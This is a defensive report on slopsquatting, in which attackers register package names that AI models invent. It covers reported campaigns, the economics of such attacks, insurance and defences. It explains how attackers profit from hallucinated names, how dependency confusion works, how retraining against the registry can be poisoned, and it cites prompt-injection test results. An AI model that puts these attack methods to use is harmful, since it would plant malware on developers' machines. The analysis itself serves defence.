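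The harm is also disputed. Koi Security described the packages as stealing passwords and keys. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) examined 88 later packages from the same publisher and found the same code, except for the address it sent data to. The code collected email addresses, details of the machine and information about the systems a company uses to build software, but no passwords or keys appear to have left any machine.

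In March 2026 the publisher told Misal and Raj that the aim was to show companies they were vulnerable and perhaps collect bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. Misal and Raj doubted this because the packages gathered more data than a test needs, never mentioned research, and came from more than 50 throwaway accounts. The publisher had already replaced the data-collecting code on a server behind some of the packages with a harmless message.

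If the explanation is true, the publisher was still investing in package names to make money, but from companies, which can pay well. Nesbitt, in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, recalls that in 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan earned over $130,000 in bug bounties by getting into more than 35 companies through package names. Birsan used the names of the companies' private packages and did not rely on AI errors.

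### Attacks reported since July 2026

Several later reports mention invented names, but they establish different things. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) covers laboratory tests by Spira and colleagues, not an attack by criminals.

*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026), published in August, describes an engineer at the software company Softjourn whose coding agent recommended a package that did not come from any real project. An attacker had already registered the name and uploaded malware. The engineer looked up the source, saw that it was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install the package. This case comes closest to the full sequence, but the account is second-hand, ends before any harm occurred, and does not establish whether the attacker got the name from a model.

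A much larger campaign the same month shows how easily the slopsquatting label can mislead. Somebody flooded npm with packages that installed malware on Windows, Mac and Linux computers. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* called the attack slopsquatting in its headline, but its text said only that the names appeared to be either AI inventions or random variations. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, repeated the claim in the French press without that caution in the headline.

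CloudSEK (2026) later traced 993 packages and reached a different conclusion. At least 850 of them copied the names of private packages at the Russian bank T-Bank. Some names contained details of the bank's internal services that nobody could have guessed, so the attacker probably had a list of the real names. The malware also stopped if it could not reach the bank's internal software store.

This technique is called dependency confusion. A company keeps its own packages in a private registry, and the attacker publishes a package with the same name in the public one. Some package managers then fetch the public package, for example because it has a higher version number. Nesbitt suggested in 2025 that models could supply such names by repeating private code from their training data, but had not seen anyone do it. CloudSEK's evidence points to an ordinary leak or theft.

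The campaign does show that publishing many packages takes little effort. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker seems to have automated creating both accounts and packages. After npm removed nine of the first ten names, the attacker resumed publishing about 25 hours later. The attacker could have used these tools to register every available name on Churilov's shared list in an afternoon, but apparently chose to target a single bank's private names instead.

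### Why use may lag behind opportunity

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers often ignore methods that researchers have shown to work. Researchers had published many mathematical attacks on machine-learning systems, often using gradients, which show how a small change to the input alters the output. But evidence from practice suggested that real attackers got past such systems with simple tricks. The argument applies only partly here, because registering a package is also a simple trick. Still, criminals who already have a simple method that works have little reason to learn another.

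Some of the alternatives also reach far more people. Amazon warned in August 2026 that North Korean hackers were hiding malware in trusted packages that millions of developers use every week (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). If an attacker adds malware to a package with a million downloads a week and the registry removes it after three hours, about 18,000 downloads take place in that time. Even if nine in ten of those were automatic copies, the remaining 1,800 would be three times the 600 successful attacks in 30 days from the earlier example, in which an invented name appears in 5 percent of answers. However, the attacker would first have to steal the login of someone who maintains the trusted package.

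An attacker who wants access to particular companies can use those companies' private package names instead, as in the T-Bank case. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes another campaign, which imitated the private packages of nine organisations and collected information about the computers that installed the imitations. This approach reaches few victims, but they all work for companies the attacker has chosen.

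People also write down names that nobody has registered. In July 2025, Eriksen followed the official instructions for a database tool and found that they included a command to run a package that did not exist (*npx Confusion*). An attacker can find such names by reading documentation, without paying model fees. Coding agents make this more dangerous because they tend to accept whatever installation instructions they find in a vendor's documentation (researcher quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*). The error in that case is the documentation writer's, since the agent followed the instructions correctly.

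The number of victims may also be too small. Suppose, generously, that every download in the three package cases had been a separate machine under an attacker's control:

| Package | Income at $0.14 per machine | Income at $5 per machine |
|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | $4,200 in three months | $150,000 in three months |
| unused-imports | $33 a week | $1,165 a week |
| react-codeshift | $0.28 a day | $10 a day |

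At the lower price, only huggingface-cli would have been worth much effort, and part of its success came from Alibaba's mistake, which an attacker could not have counted on. At the higher price, all three would have earned back the cost of a $41 search within a week, so the answer depends on whether the attacker can do more with a machine than sell access to it. Famous cases are a poor guide to the average, because nobody writes about the invented names that attract no downloads.

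Attacks may also go unrecognised. An investigator who finds a harmful package on a computer can usually tell what it did, but often can't tell whether the package's name came from a model, a colleague or a typing error. The chat may be gone, and the registry records only the download. If investigators had a one in 20 chance of recognising AI's role in each attack, there would be a 36 percent chance that 20 attacks had produced no confirmed case.

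Poor detection is a less convincing explanation for the lack of reports of a large campaign. Security companies compete to report new kinds of attack, and some have already applied the slopsquatting label on weak evidence. If one of them had found invented names behind thousands of infections, it would have had a strong incentive to publish the chat records that proved it. Small attacks, with a few victims for each name, could more easily have gone unnoticed.

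## How can a defender put a price on the threat?

Even if few criminals have looked for these errors so far, a defender has to decide how much to spend on preventing an attack. That depends on the attacker's gain, which affects whether anybody attacks, and on the victims' loss if somebody does. The two can be very different. An attacker who gets a harmful package onto a developer's computer might make $5 by selling access to it, while the developer's employer has to wipe the computer, replace every key stored on it and find out what else the attacker reached.

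A defender who looks only at the losses from an attack may expect attacks that would earn a criminal almost nothing, while one who looks only at the criminal's earnings may dismiss an attack that would do serious damage.

### What criminals earn and what they cost others

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs to other countries. Every spam email takes up some attention or filtering capacity, but spammers earn money only from the few people who buy.

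Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, divide the money into four categories:

- Criminal revenue: the criminal's takings before expenses.
- Direct losses: what victims lose, including the time they spend putting things right.
- Indirect losses: costs that fall on society in general, for example when people stop trusting online banking.
- Defence costs: spending on prevention, such as spam filters and police work.

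Adding up every category except criminal revenue gives the total cost to society. Anderson and colleagues compare cybercriminals to thieves who strip copper wire from a railway, earning little and doing damage that costs tens of thousands to repair. In 2010, the operators of the botnet behind a third of all spam earned $2.7 million from it, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion worldwide.

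The gap is smaller for older frauds that have moved online, such as payment card fraud. Anderson and colleagues think the indirect and defence costs of these frauds may be about equal to the criminals' earnings, while for newer computer crimes they may be ten times the criminals' earnings. Clayton (2020), a co-author, summarised the paper's findings as about 10 cents per person for cybercrime and about $100 per person for defence. A follow-up by most of the same researchers reached similar conclusions. According to its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), they still thought it rational to spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on responding to crimes.

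AI errors probably vary in the same way. A shop that pays a false refund claim loses roughly what the claimant gains. A harmful package is more like the copper theft, since the cleanup can cost far more than the attacker earns. These ratios are too rough to calculate the damage from the attacker's gain, or the reverse, so a defender has to estimate each separately. The damage estimate also has to exclude defence spending, or a company could count the price of a filter as part of the damage that justifies buying it.

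### Estimating the expected loss

The expected loss is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. For an invented package name, a defender can estimate it in five steps:

1. Measure the hit rate on real requests. Test questions can mislead, because AI-written ones tend to produce more invented names.
2. Estimate the success rate, for example by publishing a harmless package and counting how often people or agents on the company's own machines run it.
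3. Calculate the attacker's profit.
4. Choose a range for the annual probability of an attack, taking that profit into account.
5. Multiply both ends of the range by the victims' total loss.

Suppose, as before, that developers ask a model 2,000 relevant questions a day and an attack lasts 30 days. Assume also that the model gives the attacker's package name in 1 percent of its answers, one in five of those answers leads to a successful attack, and each victim loses $2,000. That loss equals about 32 hours of an engineer's time at the earlier rate of $62 an hour.

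| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant requests | 2,000 × 30 | 60,000 |
| Hits | 60,000 × 1% | 600 |
| Victims | 600 × 0.2 | 120 |
| Victims' total loss | 120 × $2,000 | $240,000 |
| Attacker's income | 120 × $5 | $600 |

The attacker takes in $600 from this name, and the victims lose 400 times as much. A search costs $1,160, so the attacker loses $560 if the whole cost is counted against this name, but makes about $588 from it if the cost is spread over 100 names.

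A defender can't infer the probability of an attack from the profit alone, because an attacker may not know about the opportunity or may have a better one, and a researcher or vandal may publish a package without expecting to make money. A range of expected losses therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The expected loss is $4,800 a year if the annual probability of an attack is 2 percent, and $120,000 if it is 50 percent.

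The lower figure, 2 percent a year, is about the highest rate at which malware appeared under an average invented name, judging by the registrations Churilov observed over six months. The 50 percent figure is a guess at the risk for a name that many attackers know about. A more precise hit rate would do little to narrow this 25-fold range.

A defender who can't narrow the range can ask instead how likely an attack must be for a particular defence to pay for itself:

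break-even probability = annual cost of the defence / damage it would prevent

A defence that costs $24,000 a year and prevents the whole $240,000 loss is worth buying if the annual probability of an attack is above 10 percent. At $2,400 a year, the threshold falls to 1 percent, so the defence is worth buying anywhere in the range. At $150,000, it is too expensive even if the probability is 50 percent.

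A company needs to count only its own requests when estimating its losses, but every user's requests when estimating the probability of an attack. Suppose its developers ask 20 of the 2,000 daily questions. The company can expect 1.2 victims and a loss of $2,400 per attack, or between $48 and $1,200 a year. If it also estimated the attacker's income from only those 20 questions, it would get $6 and conclude that nobody would bother. That would be a mistake, because the attacker earns money from every user of the model.

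### How much of the expected loss is worth spending

It might seem reasonable to spend up to $120,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $120,000. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb argued in 2002 that the best amount is usually much lower. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains their model, which uses four quantities:

- L is the loss if a breach occurs.
- v is the probability of a breach without further spending.
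- z is the amount spent on security.
- S(z) is the probability of a breach after that spending.

The net benefit of the spending is:

net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

The net benefit of security spending is greatest when one more dollar would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending eliminates it. For two broad families of curves with these properties, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 percent (1/e) of the loss expected without that spending.

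Suppose that spending $10,000 would halve the probability of an attack in the example, that $20,000 would cut it to a third, and so on:

S(z) = v / (1 + z / $10,000)

At the high end of the range, where the expected loss is $120,000, the best amount to spend is about $24,600, which reduces the expected loss to about $34,600. Spending another $10,000 would save only about $7,800. At the low end, where the expected loss is $4,800, the defender should spend nothing on this defence because even the first dollar saves only 48 cents. The 37 percent rule sets only a maximum, which is $44,000 at the high end and $1,770 at the low end.

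The model also implies that a defender should not always spend the most on the greatest risk. In an example from *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a manufacturer protects several databases, and a breach of any one would cost $100 million. It spends $4 million on a database with a 60 percent chance of a breach but only $3 million on one with an 80 percent chance. The example assumes that spending reduces risk more in more vulnerable databases, so after $3 million the second database has little risk left to remove.

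The 37 percent limit depends on the shape of the curve. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed curves that meet all the original conditions but justify spending up to half the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition about the curve's smoothness, he got arbitrarily close to 100 percent. On these curves, each dollar removes almost the same amount of risk until hardly any remains. For example, if each $1,000 removes a hundredth of the original risk, $100,000 removes all of it. With an expected loss of $120,000, each $1,000 saves $1,200, so the defender should spend the full $100,000, or 83 percent of the expected loss. Blocking invented names one at a time could work like this if all the names were equally dangerous.

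Willemson also points out that the model leaves out how security spending raises the attacker's costs, which matters a great deal when attackers want a profit. The attacker who spreads a $1,160 search over 100 names and earns $600 from each takes in $60,000. A defence that stops 90 percent of the installations cuts that income to $6,000, which still leaves a good profit. A defence that stops 99 percent cuts it to $600, less than the search cost, so the attack no longer pays. The last nine percentage points may therefore prevent the attack, whereas the model assumes that later spending always achieves less.

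Whoever could fix the error may also have little to lose from it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the investment model that adds the losses a breach causes to others. Suppose an attack through an invented name costs users $240,000 and costs the AI developer $5,000 in complaints and bad publicity. If the chance of such an attack is 50 percent a year, the developer's expected annual loss is $2,500, so under the 37 percent rule it would spend at most about $920. Counting the users' losses as well raises the limit to about $45,000.

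### Turning attack tests into money

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, carried out this kind of calculation for a working AI system. They built a question-answering service that looked up documents and passed them to a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The documents contained 100,000 lines of made-up names and social security numbers. They then attacked the service with an automated testing tool called Garak, both without any protection and with each of three security measures:

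- Access control kept the model from retrieving the personal data.
- Redaction removed names and numbers from documents before the model read them.
- An output filter checked the finished answer against a set of rules.

To turn the test results into probabilities, the researchers used Laplace's rule of succession:

probability of success = (successful attacks + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Under this rule, a small number of tests doesn't count as proof that an attack always or never works. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, which gives an estimated success rate of 51/52, or 98 percent. Moulton and colleagues then simulated each attack 10,000 times. Each time an attack succeeded, the program drew a loss at random between a minimum and a maximum, with values near a chosen "most likely" loss coming up most often. They divided the reduction in expected loss by the cost of the security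 measure and called the result the return on control.

| | Personal data leaked (50 attempts) | Hidden instructions obeyed (160) | Direct instructions obeyed (500) | Expected loss, all attacks | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50 | 160 | 500 | $313,712 | |
| Access control | 0 | 18 | 0 | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction | 0 | 160 | 500 | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| Output filter | 50 | 160 | 500 | $312,256 | $0.05 |

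The expected losses also include two less costly kinds of attack, on which the measures had little effect.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. Moulton and colleagues measured the success rates but took the ranges of possible losses from IBM's 2024 report on data breaches, and observed no losses in their own system. For leaked personal data, they used a minimum of $5,000, a most likely loss of $50,000 and a maximum of $500,000. The average loss is the sum of these three numbers divided by three, or $185,000, and the maximum accounts for 90 percent of it. If the maximum were $250,000, the expected loss from leaked data would fall by 45 percent with no change in the test results.

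They also assumed that every measure costs $30,000 a year, so that differences in the return would reflect only differences in protection. Real costs vary, and some are easy to overlook. The test simulated access control by making the personal data unavailable, which stopped the leaks. But an employee who needed the data for work would also have lost access, unless the company also paid for a system that could tell legitimate use from a leak.

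The calculation also leaves out the probability that anybody attacks. The 98 percent is the chance that an attack works once tried, so the return of $9.83 per dollar on an annual cost of $30,000 treats each of the five attacks as happening once a year. If the annual probability of each were 2 percent, access control would return about 20 cents per dollar. Access control pays for itself if that probability is above about 10 percent, and redaction does if it is above about 17 percent.

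Moulton and colleagues tested induced errors, using crafted input in every attack. A defender could test for systematic errors the same way by substituting ordinary requests, and could use Laplace's rule to estimate how many are needed. If an invented name never appears in 50 answers, the estimated hit rate is 1/52, or 1.9 percent. That is about the break-even rate for an attacker who must recover the full cost of a search from one name, so 50 tests can't rule out even that attack. If the cost is spread over 100 names, the break-even rate falls to about 0.02 percent, and the defender would need about 5,000 answers without the name to bring the estimate that low.

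### What a bounty can reveal

A defender can also try to learn from what other people charge. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that a reward for finding flaws could measure how hard a system is to break. If a company offers $10,000 for a new flaw and nobody claims the money, finding one probably costs more than $10,000, as long as enough capable people have seen the offer and tried. If somebody claims it, the cost was probably lower. The company can start with a small reward and raise it until someone claims it.

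A reward for invented package names would mainly show that they are cheap to find. A search for widely shared names can cost as little as $41 in model fees, so somebody would claim a $500 reward almost immediately, and others would soon submit more names. At $500 each, the 2,282 names in Churilov's study would cost a company about $1.1 million, while finding the same names itself would cost $1,160. Rewards make more sense for discovering a rule that explains many invented names at once, or a way to stop a model from inventing them.

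A bounty measures only part of what an attacker pays. A researcher who reports a flaw gets a legal payment and doesn't need money mules, so a reward too low to tempt a criminal can still attract researchers. The bounty also doesn't measure how much damage the flaw could do.

In 2006, Rainer Böhme, one of Anderson's co-authors, compared bounties with three other markets: brokers who buy and sell information about flaws, insurance, and contracts called exploit derivatives. One such contract might pay $100 if someone demonstrates a serious flaw in a certain program before the end of the year. If it trades at $20, traders collectively put the probability of that happening at about 20 percent.

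A similar contract on invented names could provide the attack probability that a bounty does not. But it would be easy to manipulate, because registering a package is free and someone holding many contracts could publish malware under an invented name to collect the payout. The payout would have to depend on something harder to bring about, such as a certain number of confirmed victims.

### What insurers cover

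An insurance premium is another possible source of information, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for pricing insurance on AI agents. In simplified form it is:

premium = expected loss × adjustments / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the design of the system, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once. Insuring the whole loss in the earlier example would cost $6,000 a year at an attack probability of 2 percent and $150,000 at 50 percent, assuming no adjustments and a profit margin of 20 percent. A defender can also work backwards from the premium to the probability. If an insurer charged $30,000, its expected loss would be $24,000, which implies a probability of 10 percent.

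Insurers do not yet have much experience to base a price on, and old claims quickly become a poor guide because the models keep changing. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest using test results instead. Ordinary tests would show how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks would show how bad a failure could get. Their lead author works for AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and so benefits if the method is widely adopted.

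Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, examined how 26 insurance products and exclusions treat 55 AI-related threats. Of the 461 combinations where they could identify a position, 53 percent covered the threat, 20 percent excluded it, and 27 percent were "silent", meaning that the threat was neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded. These figures are based on what insurers advertise and file publicly, and a contract may cover less than advertised.

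Some insurers are offering more cover for AI losses, while others are moving to exclude them. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover and links it to an audit of the customer's AI systems. Armilla, another specialist, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. That same month, American insurers gained access to standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI from their general liability policies. W. R. Berkley filed a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

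A victim of slopsquatting could have trouble working out which insurance policy applies. Leung and colleagues note that the same loss can look like a cyberattack, a software fault or a professional mistake. Malware on a company's computer looks like an ordinary break-in, which a cyber policy normally covers. But the insurer might argue that the loss began with an AI error, and the chat that would settle the question may no longer exist. If the victim loses only $2,000, the deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays, may be larger than the claim.

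The range of available cover is also a poor guide to which threats are common. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared their results with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although none of the incidents involved it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

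### Why shared errors are hard to insure

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of losing $100,000. On average, 20 customers claim each year and the insurer pays $2 million. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed 35 in fewer than one year in 1,000, so the insurer is fairly safe if it can pay $3.5 million.

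Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and that a single fault would hit all of them. The insurer pays nothing in 98 percent of years and $100 million in the other 2 percent. Claims still average $2 million a year, but the insurer needs access to $100 million at all times. If investors want an 8 percent return on the money they set aside, premiums have to cover $8 million a year for investors plus $2 million for claims. Each customer would pay about $10,000 a year, compared with about $2,280 if the losses were independent. Few customers would pay that much to insure against an average loss of $2,000 a year.

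Leung and colleagues conclude that a failure at a major AI company is hard to insure because the losses are not independent, they have no clear upper limit, and customers would not pay a premium that covered the worst case. Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also cause many losses at once, but a hurricane affects a limited area and its strength can be measured. A fault in a model can affect customers everywhere, and there is no accepted scale for its severity.

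Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply more than 80 percent of the market for such models. The paper recommends that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations. An invented package name is a hallucination, so this exclusion could remove the cover that a slopsquatting victim needs. However, Leung and colleagues found eight products that advertise cover for hallucinations. An insurer can reasonably cover an isolated mistake by one company's chatbot, but it takes a much larger risk if thousands of its customers could make the same mistake because they use the same model.

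An attack through one invented name would be small by these standards. In the earlier example, it causes $240,000 of damage, which an insurer could easily pay. But an attacker who registered 100 names, each with the same number of victims, would cause $24 million of damage, and the losses would all come at the same time.

Insurance contracts also have to define what counts as a single loss. Suppose a company that sells a coding assistant has to compensate 120 customers for $2,000 each, and its policy has a deductible of $10,000 per event. If all the losses count as one event, the insurer pays $230,000. If each customer's loss is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing, because each loss is below the deductible. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the attacks were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies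 should state in advance whether losses from similar hallucinations count as one event.

Using models from several companies makes losses more independent, and Leung and colleagues list it among the options already available to customers. It works well against an outage, since a customer can switch to a second model when the first one fails, but it offers less protection when several models invent the same name. If an attacker registered one of the names that all five models in Churilov's study produce, an insurer would still face simultaneous claims, even with its customers spread evenly over those models.

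## Which defences do most to make an error unprofitable?

A defence can make an attack not worth attempting, whereas insurance pays only after the attack has succeeded. Each defence changes a different term of the profit formula. The table shows the effect of five defences, applied one at a time, on the attacker from the earlier example, who spends $1,160 on a search, registers 100 invented package names and earns $600 from each. The 88 percent figure in the table comes from an experiment described below, and the other effects are assumptions.

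| Term | Defence | Attacker's income | Who pays | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | None | $60,000 | | |
| Hit rate | Retraining removes 88% of invented names | $7,200 | Model developer | Users of that model |
| Success rate | Users' own rules stop 90% of installations | $6,000 | Users and employers | The same users |
| Exploit lifetime | Removal after 1 day instead of 30 | $2,000 | Registry | Users of every model |
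| Fixed cost per usable name | Registry blocks 90 of the 100 names | $6,000 | Registry | Users of every model |
| Net gain | Machines hold no useful keys, so each earns $0.14 | $1,680 | Employers | Employers and their customers |

None of these defences is enough on its own, because the attacker still takes in more than $1,160. Any two together would be enough, since their effects multiply and leave the attacker at most $720. But an attacker who spent $41 in model fees to find the names would still profit against any two.

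### Making the model repeat the error less often

A coding agent that looks things up makes fewer mistakes. In TrendAI's tests, some agents halved the number of invented packages, and the coding tool Cursor did even better with live documentation and web search. Cursor still made some errors, such as recommending a JavaScript package for a Python program.

These measurements are weak. The agents attempted only ten of the 100 tasks, the ones on which the plain models had invented the most names. Some of the improvement may be chance, because extreme results tend to be less extreme on a repeat test. A model also wrote the tasks, and several called for libraries that do not exist.

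A lookup that checks only whether a package exists will accept any invented name that an attacker has registered. It filters out only unregistered names, which are harmless until an attacker registers them, so a drop in invented names can overstate the protection. Searching for the correct package works better. In the repository tests by Spira and colleagues, the model answered correctly 93 percent of the time when it had searched first.

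Retraining removes the error from the model itself. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tested a method that works in a loop:

1. The model answers programming questions that tend to produce invented packages.
2. A program checks each package name against a copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, and holds the rest of the answer close to what it was.
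4. When a question stops producing inventions, the model rewords it and the loop starts again.

In a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the share of invented packages fell from 21.2 to 2.6 percent, and the average score on coding tests rose slightly. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8 to 6.1 percent, but the coding score dropped from 77.4 to 73.2. The starting rates are high because the team chose questions that provoke inventions. The 40 test questions were rewordings of the 20 training questions, so the results show that the effect survives rewording, but not that it extends to new subjects.

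The method uses the registry to determine which names are real, so if an attacker registers an invented name first, training makes the model more likely to recommend it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that nothing in the loop would reveal it. They recommend training on a copy of the registry that somebody has checked for such packages. An old copy would be safer in this respect, but it would teach the model to avoid genuine packages published since.

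Churilov notes that the precondition is rarely met, since someone registered only about 1 percent of invented names within six months. That average may understate the risk, because an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most.

### Stopping the installation

An employer can let its developers install only packages from an approved list. Attempts to install an invented package then fail even if an attacker has registered the name, but somebody has to review every addition to the list. A half-hour review at $62 an hour costs $31. The company in the earlier example, with an expected loss of $48 to $1,200 a year, could fund between one and 38 reviews a year before they cost more than the loss. Slopsquatting alone would rarely justify the list, though the list also keeps out other malware.

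Reviewing a package once may not be enough. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a harmless script called for a package without specifying a version. The attacker could publish a harmful version after the review, so the reviewer would have had nothing to find. A lock file, which records the exact version and a checksum of each package, prevents this with almost no effort, but it doesn't help someone who first creates the file after the attacker has published the harmful version.

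Another option is an installation delay, or "cooldown", which makes the package manager ignore anything published in the last few days. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers added malware to litellm, a genuine package with 15 to 20 million installations a week. PyPI blocked the harmful versions after two and a half hours, but by then they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. A one-day delay would have protected everyone who had one in place. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of ten such attacks that the programmer William Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week.

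The benefit of a delay is less certain for invented package names. The first report about litellm came within 80 minutes, but a package with a handful of users could go unreported for weeks. If nobody finds the malware during a seven-day delay, it only shortens a 30-day attack by seven days, which cuts the attacker's income by 23 percent.

Some people also consider delays unfair. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson argues that people who wait depend on others to discover the malware. He would prefer the registry to hold every new release for a while before distributing it. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, reports Woodruff's reply that security companies find the malware and are paid to do so. The litellm case partly supports Paterson, because PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. A registry-wide hold would protect people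 who have never heard of delays, but it would also hold up urgent security fixes unless there were a way to bypass it, and attackers could try to use that bypass.

Few people turn on an optional delay. GitHub added one in July 2025 to Dependabot, its tool for updating the packages a project already uses. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted it within ten months. Most of those chose a plain seven-day delay, often after an automatic warning. Dependabot now has a three-day delay by default, which will probably reach far more projects than the optional one did. However, developers who install new packages by hand need the delay in their package manager, and the main Python and JavaScript package managers now offer one.

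TrendAI recommends installing packages suggested by AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can connect only to approved addresses and is deleted afterwards. Malware there has no keys to steal and can't send data to an attacker, but the protection ends if the developer copies the package into a real product.

Asking a person to confirm each installation takes little effort, but people tend to say yes. The request works better if it shows the package's age and number of downloads. The Softjourn engineer mentioned earlier rejected a harmful package after seeing these details.

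### Removing packages faster

PyPI (2025) handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66 percent of them within four hours and 92 percent within a day. These times are measured from when somebody reports the package, not from when it is published. Removal that soon after publication would ruin many attacks. In the example, removal after four hours would leave the attacker with $333 from 100 names.

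PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) shows how late a report can come. Somebody had already created 1,525 empty projects, possibly to prepare for a large attack. PyPI's administrators found out when a user told them that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist.

A registry could keep a list of names that models invent and check new registrations against it, so that it learns sooner when someone registers one. Of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study, 25 were registered in about six months, so his list would have produced roughly one alert a week. At that rate, a list of 200,000 names would produce only about 80 a week.

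A registry still has to decide how to respond to an alert. In *Typo squatting on PyPI*, a Python forum discussion, someone who handles such reports writes that they leave suspicious-looking projects alone until there is a clear sign of abuse. An attacker can therefore hold a name with an empty package and add the malware later. A registry that had the name on its list could at least inspect every new version.

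### Making names harder to get

PyPI began flagging new projects whose names closely resemble existing ones in 2025. A similar tool, IQT's *pypi-scan*, looks for names within two character changes of a real one, and it caught only 27 of 40 known attacks. A looser rule would catch more but also flag more innocent projects. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so many legitimate names are within two changes of a registered package, as are 81 of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented.

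Volunteers have tried registering likely names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a member of the same forum describes reserving a whole family of names used for AI tools. Others replied that this breaks PyPI's rules and that the names should go to PyPI, which can prohibit them. One critic pointed out that the volunteers would have to decide who may use each name, and that an attacker could deceive them.

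A registry that prohibits these names avoids that problem and protects users of every model. But legitimate developers lose some good names, and the registry has to deal with their complaints. PyPI handled more than 500 disputes and requests about names in 2025, after an earlier backlog of nine months.

For web domains, the brand's owner has to pay for the defence. Unit 42's count implies an average of 270 phantom domains per brand. Registering them all would cost about $3,200 a year at $12 each, and an attacker would need only one that the brand had missed.

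### Leaving less to steal

The malware in litellm collected passwords and keys, which attackers can use to infect further packages. PyPI recommends replacing stored publishing keys with Trusted Publishing, which gives the publishing system a new, short-lived key for each release. More than 50,000 projects use it, and it accounted for over 20 percent of uploads in 2025. A project's maintainers have to do the work of switching, though much of the benefit goes to people who install their package. Short-lived keys don't protect other data on an infected machine.

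If an AI system pays out money, its owner can reduce an attacker's gain by delaying payments or making them reversible, as banks do with transfers. But delays also affect honest customers. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund claims a month for $30 each, 20 of them false, and a 30-day wait exposes 45 percent of the false ones. The wait saves the shop $270, but if it drives away ten honest customers who would each have brought in $30 of profit, the shop loses $300. Delays therefore make more sense for large claims and new accounts than for everyone.

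### When variety helps

Since defences multiply, several mediocre ones can be better than one good one. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, works this out for attackers who use AI to make many different attempts. If each of k layers of defence misses a share m of attacks, and the attacker makes N attempts, then:

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − mᵏ)ᴺ

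An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through three layers of defence that each miss 10 percent of attacks, but only a 0.1 percent chance of getting through six such layers. Lohn concludes that a few more defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

This result holds only if the layers fail independently. A live lookup, an agent's own check and a retraining method that relies on the registry all depend on whether the name is registered, so an attacker can defeat all three by uploading one package under that name. An installation delay or a sandbox adds more protection because it works even when the package exists.

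The condition in Lohn's model of security layers also determines whether using several AI models helps. Suppose developers split evenly among five models, one of which gives a particular invented name in 5 percent of its answers. The hit rate across all developers is 1 percent if the other four never give that name, but 5 percent if all five give it equally often. In Churilov's data, names common to all five models made up 42 percent of the mentions, so using several models leaves much of the problem in place.

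Randomising a model's answers spreads its errors over more names without reducing the error rate, so it helps most when the registry makes it expensive to register names in bulk.

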